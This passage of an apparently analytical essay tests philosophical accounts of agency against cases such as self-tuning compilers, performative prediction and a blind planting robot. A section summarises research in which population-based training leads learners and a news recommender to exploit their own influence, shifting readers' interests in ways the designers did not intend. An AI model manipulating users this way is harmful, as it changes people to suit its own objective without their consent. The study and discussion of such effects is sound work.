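*Efficacy* depends on how much a system needs people in order to affect the world. A system has no efficacy if it only gives information to a person who then acts. It has a little if a person supervises and corrects it as it acts, or if it acts only in a virtual world. It has a lot if it changes the physical world without help. Dung accepts that people with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with their eyes, lack efficacy although they are agents.

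For *planning*, Dung borrows Butlin's condition that a system must have learned to be sensitive to instrumental value. One can check this by examining its algorithm or training, or by testing whether it gives up small gains now for larger ones later. A system scores higher the further ahead it can plan.

*Intentionality* is acting for reasons. Dung holds that a system does this if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and endorse or reject them. The beliefs must combine with one another and with different goals, and the system must adjust them to new evidence. Butlin holds that reinforcement learners with a model of their environment act for reasons, but Dung counts their behavior as a high degree of goal-directedness.

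A loop matters more to some of these dimensions than to others. Efficacy requires a system to affect the world, but the effect doesn't have to feed back to the system, so the floodgate machine scores well. Beliefs require new evidence, which need not result from the system's own actions. Planning requires a suitable history of learning, which in practice usually means a loop during training. Goal-directedness seems to require a loop in the present, since a system can hardly maintain a state against disturbances that it never senses. But Dung also says that the best way to predict large language models is to attribute to them the goal of accurate text prediction, and a model that makes a single prediction doesn't maintain any state against disturbances.

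The floodgate machine meets Dung's standard for a high degree of goal-directedness, because it works out the expected harm of each option from the option's consequences. But it probably scores zero for planning, because its programmer supplied the simulation of the river. This combination is strange, since the machine spends hours doing what most people would call planning. Dung excludes hard-wired planning because it is inflexible, but the floodgate machine can reach a different decision for every river level.

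### Whether a profile avoids the question

Comparing systems by their profiles avoids some pointless arguments. Dung counts one system as more of an agent than another overall only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. A thermostat has more efficacy than a frozen game-playing policy because it heats a real room, but the policy scores higher for planning if it learned by reinforcement. In that case, neither is more of an agent overall.

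Dung still distinguishes agents from other things. A robot that chooses its movements at random starts its own behaviour and affects the world, but it has no goal. Dung therefore holds that the other four dimensions all presuppose some goal-directedness, and that a system without any is not an agent. The question of whether an agent needs a loop then becomes whether minimal goal-directedness needs one. The floodgate machine has a goal if a goal only has to be useful for prediction, but not if the system has to maintain a state against disturbance.

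Chai and Railton also use a profile of seven capacities: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning and self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. Their example of a low profile is a robot vacuum cleaner that learns a map of a room by wandering and periodically checks the floor for dust. They see little reason not to call it an agent, as long as people remember its limits. Their account of learning explicitly includes a loop, in which the system compares the outcome of a behaviour with what it expected. A system without a loop would have a lower profile on this approach, but it is unclear how low a profile can get before the system stops being an agent.

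### Agency relative to a frame

Abel and colleagues start from the conditions in the enactive account but separate having a goal from adapting in pursuit of it. They argue that each of the four resulting conditions depends on a choice by the observer, and they call the set of four choices a reference frame.

1. *Individuality* depends on where the observer draws the boundary. A person feeling their way with a stick could count as one system with the stick or without it. For a learning program that uses a neural network, the agent could include the whole network or only its last few layers, and even which policy is best can depend on the choice.
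2. Whether a system is the *source of its actions* depends on which variables the observer includes in a causal model. Abel and colleagues take this point from Kenton and colleagues, who accept that their method can find an agent with one set of variables and none with another.
3. *Normativity*, or having a goal, depends on a principle for separating meaningful goals from trivial ones. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° could have the goal of setting it to 20°, and a rock could have the goal of rolling downhill. Any behaviour at all is consistent with a reward function that gives zero for everything.
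4. *Adaptivity* depends on which changes in behaviour count. A policy that moves left in one situation and right in another adapts if any change of output counts. It does not adapt if the observer treats the policy as one fixed function that always gives the same output for the same input.

These arguments are philosophical. Abel and colleagues leave a mathematical definition of a frame and a formal proof for later work. They also don't settle how to choose a frame, though they suggest that one could prefer frames that help predict or explain a system.

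Some answers are still better than others. A passenger on a train is at rest relative to the train and moving relative to the track, but once someone has said which they mean, there is a right answer about the passenger's speed. Similarly, once an observer has drawn the boundary and said what counts as a later input, whether a system's outputs change its later inputs is a matter of fact. No reasonable choice makes a classifier's labels change the photographs in a fixed stack. A frame can also be bad for a particular purpose. Supposing that the broken thermostat wants 20° does not help anyone predict what it will do in a cold spell.

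The four claims are also weaker than the conclusion. Abel and colleagues say that "nearly all" agents have several plausible boundaries, that "there exist cases" in which the choice of variables matters, and that "many" systems adapt in one frame and not in another. Some systems could still get the same verdict in every frame anyone would seriously use. An observer always needs a frame, but the choice of frame may change the verdict only in borderline cases.

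### A measurable necessary condition

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that frame-dependence would make agency a property of a perspective instead of the system. They propose a condition that researchers can measure, based on how a system transforms what it receives. If I is the input, R the response and ε random noise, they distinguish three classes:

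Class I: R(t) = α(t)I(t) + ε(t)

Class II: R(t) = T[I(t)] + ε(t)

Class III: Rₜ = Tₜ[Iₜ] + εₜ, where Tₜ₊₁ = G(Tₜ, Rₜ)

A Class I system only scales its input by a factor α that does not depend on the input. A Class II system can transform its input in more complicated ways and remember earlier inputs, but its rule T never changes. In a Class III system, each response can change the rule for the next input. Kagan and colleagues hold that an agent must be in Class III, but that not every Class III system is an agent.

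They tested their measurements on three simulated devices: a thermostatic switch, a memristor, and a memristor with an added mechanism that slowly adjusted its sensitivity based on its own recent activity. A memristor is an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltage or current it received before. They fed each device regular waves and a signal whose frequency rose from 0.1 to 10 cycles per second, and estimated how strongly it responded over successive four-second windows.

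The measurements distinguished the three devices. The switch responded to its input instantly and had no memory. The ordinary memristor's output lagged behind its input by a constant amount, and its response settled at a steady strength. The adaptive memristor's lag grew over time, and its response became much stronger after about 30 seconds.

The devices provide little evidence that agents must be in Class III, because none of them was clearly an agent. A counterexample would be an agent whose rule stays fixed, and the floodgate machine is a candidate. The simulated thermostat was also unusual, because it switched on and off on a timer that ignored the input, whereas a real thermostat responds to the temperature. Kagan and colleagues put classical on/off thermostats in Class I but "bang-bang" thermostats, which also only switch fully on or off, in Class II.

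The inputs were fixed in advance, so no device's output could affect its later inputs. The adaptive memristor reached Class III through feedback inside the device. Kagan and colleagues' condition therefore doesn't require a loop of sensing and acting.

The classification also depends on the choice of frame. Consider a hearing aid that halves its amplification after every sound that comes out too loud. One could say that its rule changes from "multiply by 8" to "multiply by 4", which puts it in Class III. One could also say that it always follows the same rule, which is to multiply by a stored number and halve that number after a loud output. That would make it a Class II system with a memory. Any Class III system can be redescribed this way, because G does not change. Kagan and colleagues list recurrent neural networks, which carry information from one step to the next, in Class III, although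 a network with frozen weights applies the same rule at every step.

### A compiler that times its own programs

A self-tuning compiler runs the programs it produces, which an ordinary compiler never does. Suppose a self-tuning compiler compiles a program with three different settings, and the results take 10, 8 and 9 seconds to run. It keeps the second setting and tries variations on it. *AutoPass* (2026) explains that this can take many rounds because a modern compiler may offer over 100 passes, which are separate steps that each transform the program, and their order matters. There are about 10¹⁵⁸ ways to order 100 passes even if the compiler uses each of them exactly once.

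The self-tuning compiler seems to have a loop, since each program it produces affects the next timing it receives, and that timing affects what it does next. But if the boundary includes the machine that runs the tests, the whole system takes in source code and returns one fast program, much as a calculator takes in 2 and returns 1.4142. Unlike the steps of Newton's method, though, the tests provide information that the compiler has to act to get. *AutoPass* points out that running times depend on the hardware and the program's input, so the compiler can't work them out from the source code alone.

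For Butlin, how the compiler learns matters more than whether it runs tests. If it chooses all its settings at once, times the result and starts again, it faces a bandit problem, because one trial does not change what the next could achieve. If it chooses passes one at a time, an earlier pass can change what a later one achieves. One pass might copy a small function into the place where the program uses it, which makes the program longer but no faster. A later pass might then detect that the function always returns 7 there and delete the calculation. A system that learns to choose the first pass because it makes the second possible has learned the first pass's instrumental value.

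Researchers have built systems that learn such choices. *Compiler-R1* (2025) describes a language model trained by reinforcement learning to choose and order passes. *WarmTuner* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to choose settings for one program, and achieved the best overall running times of the methods it compared. On Butlin's view, such a system is probably an agent if its training gives early choices credit for what they make possible later. If the training treats the whole list of settings as one choice, the system probably isn't an agent, although a programmer using it might not notice the difference.

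### A classifier that changes its own data

A bank that predicts which borrowers will default may charge the risky ones more, and the higher payments may cause some of them to default. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call such predictions performative because they influence the outcome they predict. The bank can retrain its model on the new records, but each new model changes the records again.

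Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose chance of landing heads depends partly on the prediction. In a version with specific numbers, the model predicts a probability of 0.5 + θ for heads, and the true probability is 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.2θ. (For a second kind of coin, heads and tails are swapped.) If the model starts with θ = 0, the coin lands heads 70% of the time, so retraining sets θ to 0.2. The new prediction raises the true probability to 74%, so the next round sets θ to 0.24, and the one after that to 0.248. The values approach 0.25, where the model predicts 75% and the coin lands heads 75% of the time. Retraining a model with θ = 0.25 changes nothing, so they call it stable.

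A model with θ = 1/3 would have a smaller average squared error than the stable model, 0.183 instead of 0.188, even though it would predict 83% when the true probability was only 77%. Exaggerating the bias makes the coin more predictable, which reduces the error slightly more than the inaccuracy increases it. If μ is the part of the bias that does not depend on the model and ε is the strength of the model's influence, the stable value of θ is μ/(1 − ε) and the value that minimizes the error is μ/(1 − 2ε).

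Retraining misses the best value because each round treats the latest data as given. The classifier's outputs change its later inputs, and it uses those inputs to correct itself, so over many rounds it meets both the effect claim and the use claim. But it never chooses a prediction in order to change the data, so it fails Butlin's condition. It probably also fails the last clause of Franklin and Graesser's definition for the same reason.

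The loop may also fail to settle. In another of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is always 0 if the prediction is at least 0.5 and always 1 if it is lower, so retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that when predictions strongly influence outcomes, a single stable model may not exist or may be very hard to compute.

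Engineers can sometimes stabilise the loop even then. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) considers a video service whose predictions of watch time come partly true because it displays videos with high predictions more prominently. Suppose a video's quality is worth 1 minute of watch time and each predicted minute adds 2 more. Starting from 0, retraining predicts 1, 3, 7 and then 15 minutes. If the engineers add a penalty for large predictions, the updated prediction can be (1 + 2 × the last one)/5, which gives 0.2, 0.28 and 0.312 and settles at 1/3. That figure is far too low, but better videos still get higher predictions if every video responds in the same way. The classifier settles there because of the penalty its engineers chose, not because it prefers that point.

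### When training rewards the influence

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) found that changing the training method can lead a system to exploit its influence. They call an incentive hidden if a learner could do better by following it but behaves as if it did not exist.

In one test, a learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting adds 0.5 to its reward in the current round but lowers its next reward by 1. A learner that always defects therefore gets −0.5 per round, while one that always cooperates gets 0. Krueger and colleagues trained learners to maximize only the current round's reward, and with ordinary training the learners defected, as intended.

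They then added an outer loop, population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%. Learners that cooperate collect more reward, so the outer loop copies them, and with large populations the learners often ended up cooperating. Individual learners were not meant to optimise for reward in the next round, but the outer loop favoured those that acted as if they did.

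Krueger and colleagues found a similar effect in a simulated news service, where each recommendation increased readers' interest in a topic and affected whether they came back. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, but readers' interests and the mix of readers also changed faster. The extra change appeared only with learners that were more than 60% accurate, presumably because less accurate ones could not exploit their influence. Moving learners between copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own earlier actions, largely fixed the problem in the simple tests but not in the news service.

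By Butlin's standard, a retrained classifier isn't an agent, but adding the outer loop may make it one. Examining a single prediction would not reveal the difference.

Behaviour over many rounds can also mislead. Q-learners that ignored all future rewards, with no outer loop, still cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. Their current move usually matched their previous one, so they mostly compared cooperating after cooperating, which earns 0, with defecting after defecting, which earns −0.5. This correlation in their data led them to cooperate. An observer using the intentional stance would naturally say that they wanted the later reward.

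Kenton and colleagues test whether a system's policy would change if its actions affected the world differently. By this test, a recommender can influence people in a goal-directed way even if its designers tried to prevent this. One proposal they discuss is to reward a recommender for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of for actual clicks. If the designers build that model from records of past clicks, a change in how recommendations affect people will change the model, and then the recommender's policy. The ordinary retrained classifier seems to pass this test too, because retraining would move θ from 0.25 to 0.2 if the coin stopped responding to predictions. The test is therefore easier to pass than it sounds, since this retraining would correct the classifier's accuracy, not search for a better way to move the coin.

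### A long plan with no sensing

Suppose a farm robot receives a map of a field, plans 5,000 movements and then plants seeds for nine hours without sensing anything. If a stone pushes it ten centimetres to the left in the first hour, it will plant every later seed ten centimetres too far left. The robot carries out thousands of planned actions without a sensing-acting loop, unlike a thermostat, which has a loop but no plan.

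The verdicts on this robot are inferences from each account's conditions. A loop definition excludes the robot for the same reason it excludes the compiler, even though the robot changes the world all day. On Dung's dimensions, it has high efficacy but maintains no state against disturbance. On Bratman's account, it would have a plan it can't reconsider, which makes it more like someone following a recipe than someone with an intention. Butlin's account would exclude it if a programmer wrote its planning method, but perhaps not if it had learned to plan by reinforcement.

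The time span considered matters as much as the system's boundary. If the system includes the planning stage, the robot chose its movements because of where they would put the seeds, and a different map would have led to different movements. If it includes only the nine hours of planting, the robot follows a fixed list of movements, like a music box, and would have done the same if an engineer had written the list by hand. It seems reasonable to say that the robot acted when it made and carried out its plan, but had no control over the planting once the planting began.

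### How the accounts classify eight systems

The table compares the verdicts of five accounts: Franklin and Graesser's loop definition, Butlin's learning account, Barandiaran and colleagues' enactive account, Kenton and colleagues' causal account, and, in the last column, Dung's test of minimal goal-directedness. An asterisk marks a verdict that the account's own authors give, and the other verdicts are inferences.

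| System | Loop definition | Learning | Enactive | Causal | Minimal goal-directedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary compiler | No | No | No | Only with its makers | No |
| Image classifier | No | No* | No | Only with its training | Unclear |
| Thermostat | Yes* | No | No | Only with its designers* | Yes |
| Bandit learner | Yes | Generally no* | No | Yes* | Yes |
| Frozen policy from reinforcement learning | Yes, if it runs in a loop | Yes* | No | Only with its training* | Yes |
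| Retrained classifier | Probably not | No, unless training rewards its influence | No | Yes, with its retraining | Unclear |
| Blind plan executor | No | No, unless it learned to plan | No | Only with a planner that can adapt | Doubtful |
| Language-model agent | Yes | Yes, if it learns from its attempts* | No | Yes, if it can use news of changed effects | Yes |

The classifier is unclear in the last column because it resembles both a calculator, which has no goals according to Dung, and a language model, which Dung says has the goal of accurate prediction. Butlin's verdict on the language-model agent concerns Reflexion.

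All five accounts exclude an ordinary compiler on its own, but this is weak evidence that a loop is necessary, because their reasons differ. These reasons are that the compiler gets no feedback from its output, has learned nothing, has nothing at stake, and would not change its rule if the programs it produces had different effects. The thermostat, which has a loop but no learning, and the frozen policy, which has learned but may run only once, help distinguish these reasons.

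### A procedure for a new system

People who disagree about whether a new system is an agent often disagree partly about which system they mean. Five questions can help separate these two disagreements, and a news recommender that engineers retrain every week serves as an example.

1. *What are the boundary and the time span?* The system might be the model while it makes one recommendation, or the model, its readers and the retraining process over a year.
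2. *Do its outputs change its later inputs?* During one recommendation they don't. Over a year they do, because readers' interests shift and some readers leave.
3. *Does it use those changes?* The model on its own does not, because its weights are fixed between updates. The retraining process does, because it fits the next model to the new clicks.
4. *Did such changes shape it, and did its training reward them?* Ordinary retraining adjusts to changes in readers without favouring models that cause them. An outer loop that keeps whichever models do best over several months may favour models that make readers easier to predict.
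5. *What is the classification for?* A regulator who is worried about manipulation should look at the whole year and pay most attention to the fourth question. An engineer who wants to know how the current model would handle a sudden change in readers should look at the frozen model and ask whether it can respond before the next update. A court that has to decide who is to blame will need more than these answers, because a system could both exploit its effects on readers and have learned to do so without any grasp of why that might be wrong.
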